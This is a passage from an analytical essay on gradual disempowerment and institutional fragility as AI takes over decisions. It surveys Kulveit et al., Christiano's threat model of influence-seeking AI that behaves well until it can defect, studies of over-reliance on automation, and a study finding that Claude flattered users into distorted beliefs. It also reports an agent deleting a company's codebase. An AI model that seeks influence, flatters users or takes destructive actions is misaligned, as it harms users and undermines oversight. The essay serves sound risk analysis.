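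An institution can also run out of time to recover. Claimants need to eat during the three years of retraining, so the agency would probably have to keep using the faulty program until the new officials were ready. A court, by contrast, depends on people accepting its rulings. If they spent those years settling disputes in other ways, they might not come back.

None of the institutions discussed so far has failed permanently in this way. Veterans Affairs still employs thousands of people who can read a claims file, and the Norwegian doctors did about as well without AI as they had before using it. The case for taking permanent failure seriously therefore rests on how fallbacks disappear, not yet on an example of an institution that tried to rebuild one and could not.

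## Gradual disempowerment without bodies

A benefits agency could pay every claim correctly and on time while claimants, officials and voters lose any say over who gets paid and how much. This loss would be less obvious than a collapse after a faulty update, because the agency's staff would find nothing to repair.

*Gradual disempowerment* is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation step by step. While a fragile institution works badly after a shock, institutions in gradual disempowerment may work very well but no longer serve people.

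Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this danger in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They ask why governments, markets and cultures serve people as well as they do. Part of their answer is *explicit control*, which people exercise when they vote, strike, boycott or choose what to buy. The rest is *implicit alignment*, in which institutions have to serve humans to some extent because they need human work. A government that depends on taxpayers, nurses and soldiers has to keep enough of them healthy, trained and willing, even if no minister cares about them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit alignment matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it.

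Their argument consists of six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states currently give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. Explicit human action keeps them that way, and so does their reliance on human labour and thought.
3. If they come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and they may drift away from what people want.
4. Where they already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
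5. They affect each other, so a fault in one can make the others worse. A rich company, for example, can buy influence over its regulators.
6. If they all drift, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves.

### The economy, culture and the state

People influence the economy through their wages. They earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so companies make those things. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. If AI does the work, the money that paid for labour goes elsewhere.

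People could lose influence this way while getting richer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and households buy 70 of them. It grows to 300, and households now buy 90. That is 29% more, but their share of spending has fallen from 70% to 30%, so companies have more to gain from supplying data centres than from supplying families. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment. It becomes *absolute* if AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

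Somebody presumably owns the data centres, so a few people might become very powerful instead of humanity as a whole losing power. Kulveit and colleagues accept this danger but doubt that the owners could follow what their AI systems were doing at such speed and scale. The two outcomes would differ little for a family that can no longer afford its rent.

In culture, ideas need people to carry them. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear when they lose out to other groups, which limits the harm it can do. If AI systems can write, select and spread ideas, a harmful idea could persist without healthy human followers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a generally sympathetic response, calls this a great point. But this limit has always allowed genocide, so it is hard to say how much protection people would lose.

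States need citizens for taxes, administration and defence. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed rulers towards more responsive institutions. They compare a state funded by taxes on AI profits to one funded by oil, which needs its citizens less and can ignore them more easily. Officials and soldiers can also refuse orders, and a government that replaces them with software no longer has to worry about that.

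Oil states are the best evidence for any of the three mechanisms, because they are real countries whose governments depend less on their people. They also show the result isn't inevitable. Norway has earned a great deal from oil for decades and is still a democracy, though it was one before it found oil.

A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would help with the loss of wages, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that it would make people dependent on the state when the state no longer depends on them.

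### Where a body would matter

None of the six claims mentions a body. A claim could still need one, or need grounded common sense, or need only an AI that institutions prefer to a human:

| Claim | Does the AI need a body? | Does it need grounded common sense? | Is it enough that institutions prefer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions now serve people fairly well | No AI involved | No AI involved | No AI involved |
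| Explicit control and reliance on people keep them that way | No AI involved | No AI involved | No AI involved |
| Less reliance on people weakens human influence | Only to replace manual work | Only where the buyer insists on it | Yes, for office work |
| AI pursues harmful rewards more effectively | No, if it can earn them through software | It helps, but trial and error can often replace it | No, the AI must also be good at earning the reward |
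| Trouble spreads between the economy, culture and the state | No | No | Yes, because money and politics spread it |
| People lose influence, and perhaps their livelihoods | Not to lose influence, but probably to lose food and land | Probably, once nobody is left to correct mistakes | Yes, while the institutions keep working |

*Gradual Disempowerment* mentions physical labour only in passing. The 60% figure covers manual as well as mental work, and the paper briefly mentions autonomous military units. It argues that AI differs from earlier machines because it could outperform people in nearly all *cognitive* domains.

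But Kulveit and colleagues also describe labour's share of income falling towards zero, which could hardly happen while people still did the building, farming and nursing. So the most extreme outcomes depend on robots, or something like them, though the paper doesn't state this.

The concession threatens the argument in another way. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence because of "more competitive machine alternatives to humans in almost all societal functions". If disembodied systems lack grounded common sense, they may be worse than people at many of these functions. Institutions that kept their staff would then do better than those that didn't, and human influence would survive.

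An AI could displace people without doing their jobs better or overpowering them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists three forms of disempowerment that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguished. In *domination*, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In *incapacitation*, they undermine people's power to get things worth having. In *disenfranchisement*, they play the key role in determining humanity's future. A mediocre system is unlikely to dominate anybody, but it could disenfranchise people if institutions let it make enough of the decisions.

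### Would worse machines still replace people?

An institution compares people and machines by their cost to it and the quality it can see. Suppose an official at an agency decides claims for £20 each and gets 4% wrong, while a program decides them for £1 each and gets 6% wrong. Each mistake costs the claimant £2,000, but the agency has to pay for only one mistake in ten.

| | Cost to the agency per claim | Cost to everyone per claim |
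|---|---|---|
| Official | £28 | £100 |
| Program | £13 | £121 |

The agency saves £15 a claim by choosing the program, although society loses £21. The program is worse than the official but still more competitive, because the agency chooses based on its own costs. Kulveit and colleagues note something similar in culture, where people adopt AI songs and stories because they are cheap and personalised, even though the best humans can still make better ones.

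This reply is strong for benefits agencies, insurers and courts, where the people harmed by a mistake seldom chose who made the decision. It is much weaker where customers notice poor quality and can leave. Commonwealth Bank, for example, reversed its job cuts because it still needed staff to answer its phones. AI systems that perform poorly could therefore take over many official decisions without taking over the economy.

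Another reply is that AI's lack of a body matters little because the jobs that give people influence are largely office jobs. Caseworkers, judges, loan officers, editors and ministers' advisers mostly read and write, which a program can do without a body. They can also quietly decline to apply a cruel rule, and a program that takes over their work removes that discretion.

But people also have influence because of work they do with their hands. Dockers can close a port, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

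A made-up split can illustrate how much influence people might keep if physical and care work stayed human. Kulveit and colleagues don't divide labour's 60% share of income between physical and office work, but suppose half of it pays for physical and care work, and AI takes over all the office work. If nothing else changed, labour's share would fall to 30%. It would fall further if former office workers competed for the remaining jobs and pushed down wages, but it could also be higher, because work that machines can't do may become more valuable. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before machines can do everything.

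Income is a poor measure of influence, because a few thousand power engineers on strike could stop more of the economy than a million clerks. People would probably lose most of their power to make decisions but keep most of their power to disrupt the economy. Even that guarantees them only limited protection, since slave plantations depended entirely on human labour and this did very little for the slaves. A government that needed builders and carers but no clerks might also see less reason to pay for universities.

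The remaining reply is that people may stop learning a skill before any machine can replace it, which Kulveit and colleagues call *anticipatory disinvestment*. A student might be considering five years of training for a job she could then do for 35 years. If she thinks there is a 10% chance each year that a machine will permanently take over the job, she can expect only about five years of work. She may sensibly choose something else, even if no machine ever takes over the job. Employers who expect automation have the same reason not to train her.

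*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes employers cutting junior jobs to save money while their software still depends on human judgment, checking and maintenance. These cuts threaten the future supply of people who can do that work.

This depends on beliefs about the machine's future rather than on its competence, so the concession hardly affects it. However, it partly corrects itself. If too few people train, those who did can charge more, which attracts others after a delay of at least five years. If the machines really are poor, a shortage of skilled people makes institutions work badly, so the result is again fragility. The shortage leads to disempowerment only if the machines are good enough to keep things running without those people.

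### Evidence from chatbot conversations

People can also hand over personal decisions to AI without any institution replacing them. Sharma and colleagues looked for this in the 1.5 million Claude conversations mentioned earlier, which took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The paper counts a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't really her own, or her actions go against her values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's values, so the paper mostly measures the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

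These are their main rates, except that the figure for severe potential to distort actions comes from BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*:

| | Rate |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort actions | About 1 in 6,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
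| Moderate or severe potential, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential, in conversations about software development | Below 1% |

The rates are low, but at a hundred million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 a day. Harm is probably more common than the transcripts show, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. Some users did, including people who had sent romantic partners or relatives messages Claude wrote and then felt that "it wasn't me".

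In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, particularly after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether this came from a change in the models, in who gave feedback, or in how much people were willing to confide.

Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs through flattering agreement. It confirmed what they already suspected, for example that their colleagues were spying on them. This requires no body and very little common sense, so the study is good evidence that a disembodied system can mislead people without being especially clever.

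The study by Sharma and colleagues is much weaker evidence for gradual disempowerment. Someone who lets a chatbot write to her ex-husband can still vote and strike. Sharma and colleagues suggest that personal reliance on AI could lead to gradual disempowerment through work, since people who rely on AI will compete with people who don't before AI competes with anyone on its own. If the AI users win and their work reflects human values less well, the economy and culture could drift away from those values. That is plausible, but the study did not test it.

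### Between disempowerment and collapse

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a slow and a sudden way for people to lose control. In the slow one, machine learning is much better at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly than goals they can't. A police force can use it to bring down reported crime. At first this mostly means preventing crime, but eventually it is easier to suppress complaints and hide failures. The same happens in companies and legislatures. People get richer for a while, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

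This closely resembles gradual disempowerment, because each institution succeeds by its own measure. It also fits the concession fairly well, since a system doesn't need to understand fear of crime to discover by trial and error that a longer complaint form produces fewer complaints.

In the sudden version, training produces AI systems that seek influence. They behave well until society can no longer recover from what Christiano calls a "correlated automation failure". Then a war or a cyberattack makes a few systems fail, which makes others fail, and the influence-seeking systems stop cooperating. This scenario starts out like institutional fragility, with many brittle systems and no fallback, but its ending requires machines that understand the world in detail, and under the concession no machines do.

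The sudden scenario probably also requires physical force. The researcher Carl Shulman complained that readers would miss the robot armies implied by the post. Christiano replied in the comments that they were important to the sudden scenario but not a short-term concern in the slow one. If AI systems have no bodies and lack common sense, the slow scenario still largely applies. Only the chain of failures from the sudden scenario does, since machines can fail together without pursuing any goal.

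In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) focuses on the chain of failures. She contrasts *decisive* risk, an abrupt catastrophe such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine, with *accumulative* risk, in which smaller disruptions wear down a society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse it can't recover from. Her scenario combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance and lost trust, economic disruption, and rights violations.

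Accumulative risk is closer to fragility at the scale of a whole society. AI's mistakes help weaken society, so the risk can grow even if AI is no better than people at their jobs. But people also influence institutions through trust and legal rights, so they could lose that influence as trust and rights weaken, long before anything collapses.

### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's scenarios leave out how people respond. He argues that in these scenarios each loss makes the next more likely, no feedback slows the process, and there is little conflict. Yet English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike for rules on AI. Jedlička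 adds that many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled and may organise better than the Luddites did. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to go different ways, which makes a uniform worldwide slide less likely.

This is a strong objection to anyone who forecasts a smooth decline, but it is less fair to *Gradual Disempowerment*. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion, that countries which held back would fall behind, and that AI could help governments stop protests before they grew. So they expect resistance to fail. The Luddites did lose, and Jedlička himself notes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived.

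Whether resistance would lose this time depends partly on whether AI has bodies. Surveillance software can identify the organisers of a strike, but somebody has to arrest them, and police officers and soldiers can refuse if they are still human. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that disempowerment is permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Strikes and refused orders are such means, so Jedlička's objection is stronger if AI is disembodied than if it has robots. His hope for skilled workers is weaker, though, because a strike by office staff puts little pressure on an employer whose software can do their work.

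Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a revolt, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. He also concedes that people whose jobs depend on AI might organise to defend it.

If machines lack common sense, their public failures might keep institutions from delegating ever more to them. Suppose institutions hand another 6% of their decisions to AI each year, and each scandal makes them take back 1%. If full delegation would produce 20 scandals a year, and partial delegation proportionally fewer, delegation stops growing at 30%, where six scandals a year cancel the increase. Now suppose developers fix the most embarrassing faults, so that full delegation would produce only five scandals a year. Institutions then never take back more than 5% a year, which is less than the 6% they hand over, so they eventually delegate everything.

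Hiding the faults would have the same effect as fixing them. Christiano similarly worried that if people handle small failures well, they may never get a medium-sized one that warns them in time.

Scandals can also direct attention to the wrong problem. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that institutions respond to visible crises and neglect slow structural ones, and that each crisis uses up the analysts and money they need for prevention. In his simulation of a world with far more capable AI, people permanently lose the ability to contest decisions within 15 to 20 years. Standard safeguards, such as ways to challenge a decision, extend this to 25 to 35 years. These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions and are not a forecast.

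Institutions usually respond to a scandal by fixing whatever caused it. If a program wrongly stops payments to people in hospital, the agency is likely to demand one that checks hospital records. Claimants would be better off, but they would have no more say in the decisions. Public failures can therefore slow the spread of inaccurate programs, but they do little to stop accurate ones from taking over decisions that people used to influence.

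## Does the concession lower or raise structural risk?

Suppose the sceptics are right that disembodied systems lack grounded common sense. Whether that makes institutions safer depends on what we compare these systems with. Comparing them with AI that has common sense shows whether the lack itself reduces risk. An agency deciding whether to buy the program would compare it with human officials. A third comparison is with delegating nothing. The agency might then have too few officials, so claims would wait, as hundreds of thousands did at the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

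The answer can depend on what the AI is compared with. A program that gets 2% of claims wrong might be worse than a grounded AI, better than overworked officials and much better than a two-year queue. People who operate machines seem to make this kind of comparison. *Understanding Is Key* describes research in which people running a simulated pasteurisation plant turned to an unreliable automatic system when they could no longer manage the plant by hand.

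### Two arguments about the same machine

The reassuring argument goes like this:

1. A system without common sense is less competent.
2. Institutions give less authority to less competent systems.
3. A system with less authority does less damage.

The alarming argument starts from the same premise:

1. A system without common sense is less competent.
2. Institutions mostly judge a system by its cost and its record on ordinary cases, so it gets about as much authority as a better one would.
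3. With the same authority, a less competent system does more damage.

Dennett's warning about clueless machines is one version of the alarming argument. The scientist and entrepreneur Gary Marcus gave another in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, written in the days of GPT-4, where he worried about "mediocre AI" that is unreliable but widely deployed. He thought power mattered more than intelligence, since one fool with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise observes that a narrow ability can have large consequences if it influences a critical decision. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published risks, has separate categories for lack of capability and dangerous capabilities.

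The two arguments disagree about how far delegation falls when competence falls. If a program becomes twice as likely to be wrong, the agency has to take away more than half of the program's decisions to reduce the number of mistakes. If it takes away only a third, there will be a third more mistakes than before. The reassuring argument therefore holds only if institutions' reliance falls by a larger factor than the error rate rises.

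### A comparison with invented numbers

The time it takes to notice mistakes also matters. If errors keep arriving at a steady rate, the number of wrong decisions awaiting correction at any moment is the number of decisions a month, times the error rate, times the months until somebody notices. All the figures here are invented:

| | Decisions a month | Error rate | Months until noticed | Wrong decisions before correction |
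|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly incompetent system | 1,000 | 10% | 1 | 100 |
| Fluent ungrounded system | 100,000 | 1% | 24 | 24,000 |
| Grounded system | 200,000 | 0.1% | 6 | 1,200 |
| Human officials | 100,000 | 3% | 3 | 9,000 |

The fluent system makes 1,000 mistakes a month, compared with the officials' 3,000, but leaves far more uncorrected. It is the better choice for limiting how many people receive a wrong decision, while the officials are better for limiting how long people have to live with one.

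If the agency noticed the fluent system's errors in three months instead of 24, the system's total would be 3,000, well below the human officials' total. At nine months, the two totals would be equal. The fluent system would match the grounded one if the agency noticed the errors in about five weeks.

The calculation doesn't account for correlation, so it treats 24,000 unrelated mistakes the same as 24,000 mistakes about hospital patients. It also counts every mistake equally, whether the program prints the wrong opening hours or stops someone's food benefits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025, which the table would count as one wrong decision.

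The table counts the grounded system's mistakes, but its biggest omission is the danger that a very capable system might pursue aims of its own, or be good enough to leave people with no say. The Singapore paper warns that AI is hardest to align or control when it combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A grounded system that decides 200,000 cases a month is probably closer to this than a fluent system that can't work out why a man in surgery missed an interview. This omission favours the sceptics, because if disembodied systems can't become capable enough to pose this danger, the concession removes a risk that could outweigh everything in the table.

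### How reliance responds to reliability

People rely less on machines that err more often. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once and an imperfect alarm helped with one of them. The more often the alarms were right, the more often people followed them without checking. People mostly checked alarms that were less than about 70% reliable and mostly followed more reliable ones without checking.

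This response is probably too weak to support the reassuring argument. Schuler's estimate appears to mean that blind following falls by 0.74 percentage points for each point of reliability lost. Suppose people blindly follow 60% of alarms when 90% are real. If only 80% are real, they blindly follow 52.6%. False alarms that people blindly follow then rise from 6% to 10.5% of all alarms, because the share of alarms that are false doubles while blind following falls by only about an eighth.

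People also adjust their trust in machines slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants delegated more when they thought the AI was more accurate, but new evidence changed their beliefs only about half as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, a machine's initial reliability affected how much people trusted it, but their trust did not track later changes in its reliability.

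A consistently mediocre machine may be harder to supervise than one whose performance varies. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* reports that 40 people in a flight simulation noticed far fewer automation failures when reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people caught more failures when a system was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

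There is also good evidence that people often trust machines too little. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* tested aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two better aids improved performance, but people used them less efficiently than the 60% aid because they ignored good advice too often. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* suggests that people expect machines to be perfect and so underestimate the ones that aren't. It also notes that people often keep using an aid that is too unreliable to help, because this frees their attention for other work.

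Teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) answered questions with AI help. They missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct AI answer, and they abandoned their own correct answer for the AI's wrong one only 1.7% of the time. But that second rate rose above 10% when two AIs agreed on the wrong answer, which happens often if models make similar mistakes.

People are poor at telling which advice to reject. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. With the simplest form of advice, they made the right decision in only 61.8% of trials, so they would have done better to follow the AI every time. They rejected correct advice in about 24% of trials and wrong advice in 11%. More detailed advice with explanations raised their accuracy to 66.9%, but only because they followed the AI more often, and they were no better at telling good advice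 from bad.

All these experiments studied individuals or small teams. An institution might react more strongly when a program becomes less reliable, because it can cancel a contract for thousands of officials at once, or less strongly, because it has dismissed the people who could do the work instead. Researchers could test this by following many agencies as their programs became more or less accurate and recording how many decisions officials still made themselves.

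### Is a middling system the most dangerous?

The most dangerous system is probably one that people trust but that still makes enough mistakes to need checking, since nobody relies on a hopeless system and a perfect one makes no mistakes.

A simple formula shows where. Let *r* be the share of cases a system gets right, and suppose an institution delegates a share *r*ᵏ of its decisions to it without checking. A larger *k* means a choosier institution. The share of all decisions that the system gets wrong is:

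harm = *r*ᵏ × (1 − *r*)

The share of the institution's decisions that are wrong because of the system is highest when *r* = *k* / (*k* + 1). If *k* is 1, the most dangerous system is right half the time and causes errors in 25% of decisions. If *k* is 9, the most dangerous system is right 90% of the time and causes errors in only 3.9% of decisions. A choosier institution, with a higher *k*, therefore suffers far less damage, and the systems that damage it most are usually right.

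The effect of losing competence depends on how reliable the system is to begin with. For the institution with *k* = 9, a fall in reliability from 99% to 95% raises the harm from 0.9% to 3.2% of decisions, but a fall from 80% to 60% lowers it from 2.7% to 0.4%. So the alarming argument is right if a lack of grounding keeps a system at 95% instead of 99%, and the reassuring argument is right if it keeps a system at 60% instead of 80%.

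Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, a researcher at Harvard Business School, offered a reason for such a pattern in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. In his model, a recruiter can accept an AI's assessment of a candidate or put in the effort to find out the truth. Suppose the effort of checking offsets a tenth of the value she places on a right decision, so she checks whenever she is less than 90% sure. If the AI never leaves her more than 80% sure, she checks every candidate and makes no mistakes. If it always leaves her 92% sure, she checks nobody and gets 8% wrong. With a perfect AI, she again makes no mistakes.

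The recruiter is right to stop checking by her own standards, though perhaps not by those of the candidates she misjudges. She would rather accept a 92% chance of being right than do the work needed to be certain.

Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. Some had a perfect AI, some had one that was about 85% accurate, some had one that was about 75% accurate, and some had none. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent more time on each application and did better than those with the 85% AI. But the difference in performance was statistically significant only on a scale that included the recruiters' confidence, not on whether they were right or wrong. Recruiters with any AI also did better on average than those without one. The experiment is therefore some evidence that people can do worse with a more accurate AI,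 but it doesn't support the idea that they do worse with a middling AI than with none.

The weaker AI's advantage came mostly from experienced recruiters, because they were more likely to think for themselves. An agency that lets its experienced staff go can't expect the same benefit from a weaker AI.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, reach a similar conclusion about workers who are bad at checking. Using the figures from their main example, suppose a worker is right 75% of the time, a right answer is worth 14 points to her, and doing the task herself takes 1 point of effort. She can't spot the AI's errors. If the AI is right 65% of the time, delegating saves her 1 point of effort but loses her 0.10 × 14 = 1.4 points through extra errors, so she does the work herself. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating loses her only 0.7 points, so she delegates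 everything and the accuracy of her work falls from 75% to 70%.

This also means that delegation can jump, so an agency might see no change in delegation through several improvements in the AI and then a sudden increase. The model is theoretical. Huang and colleagues illustrate how to apply it with data from a clinician who read chest X-rays about a third faster with AI but was right in 39.5% of cases, compared with 44.7% alone. There were only 38 cases, so the difference in accuracy is two cases.

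The danger in the middle disappears if people check as much as they should. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) considers a worker who needs five minutes on average to find an error in an AI's draft and ten to repair it, while an error she misses takes up 600 minutes later. She saves time by checking until the chance of a remaining error is 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. She checks longer if 20% of drafts are wrong than if 2% are, but either way about 0.85% of the drafts she passes on contain an error. With this much checking, a less competent AI takes more of the agency's time but does not make its work less accurate.

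This worker has to know the AI's error rate and bear the full loss from her mistakes. If she bears only 60 of the 600 minutes, by the same formula she should stop checking when the error rate falls below 5 / (60 − 10), or 10%. She then has no reason to check drafts that are wrong 2% of the time. If she believes the AI errs a tenth as often as it does, she can let through up to ten times as many errors. Lijo tested this kind of over-trust on an AI reviewer, not on people. When he told it that the drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they did, it missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of them, compared with none when he gave it the true rate.

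Officials with quotas rarely suffer the full consequences of a wrong decision, and they seldom learn how often a program gets unusual cases wrong. So the middle is probably more dangerous for a benefits agency than for a person who uses AI to do her own accounts.

### A country with a better model than its staff

Suppose every agency in a country uses the same ungrounded model. Officials used to get 3% of cases wrong, and the model gets only 1% wrong. All of its errors are in the 2% of cases that call for common sense, and it gets half of those wrong.

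The model makes two thirds fewer mistakes than human officials, and people with ordinary lives no longer suffer any. For the man who was in surgery, the chance of a wrong decision has risen from 3% to 50%. Going to another agency doesn't help him, because it uses the same model.

The country could cut its overall error rate from 1% to 0.06% by sending the unusual cases to officials, if the officials got 3% of them wrong. But somebody has to recognise these cases, and the model is bad at this. Officials could pick them out if they read the files, or claimants could have a right to ask for a person.

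The model's good record makes either arrangement hard to keep. Dennett wrote in his Edge essay that a doctor who defied a diagnostic system with a better record than human experts would be "asking for a malpractice suit". An official who overrides a model that beats her colleagues takes a similar risk, and a finance minister will ask why the country still employs her. The model's competence thus leads the country to drop the officials it needs when the model's lack of common sense causes mistakes.

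A grounded model would better protect this country from wrong decisions, but it would probably displace the officials faster. Whether it would lower structural risk overall depends on how much the country values keeping people in charge once they are no longer needed to catch mistakes.

### A country with a foolish model

Even if everybody knew the agencies' model was foolish, people might still rely on it, because they don't always avoid a machine they have seen fail. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, all 26 participants followed a robot in a mock fire with artificial smoke, although half had watched it guide them badly minutes earlier.

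The experiment was small and tested an unusual situation. The researchers told CBS News that people probably saw the robot as an authority, and that they were less likely to trust a faulty robot in simulations without an emergency. Most benefit claims are not emergencies, so officials might be more sceptical. Even so, an official who knows the model is foolish can't do much about it if her quota leaves no time to open the file.

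Suppose the agencies give the foolish model all 100,000 decisions a month, and it gets 10% of them wrong. Because everybody expects mistakes, they notice them within a month, so about 10,000 wrong decisions await correction at any time. The officials in the earlier comparison had slightly fewer. The fluent system had more than twice as many, although it makes only a tenth as many mistakes as the foolish model.

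Accepting the sceptics' premise protects people here, even though delegation has not fallen. A claimant who says the program got her case wrong is likely to be believed, and no court would presume that the program was right, whereas English courts presumed that Horizon was. The agencies also have an obvious reason to keep staff who can decide claims.

This protection depends on having enough of those people. If the agencies can correct only 6,000 decisions a month, the backlog of known mistakes grows by 4,000 a month. After six months it reaches 24,000, as many as the fluent system leaves uncorrected, and it keeps growing.
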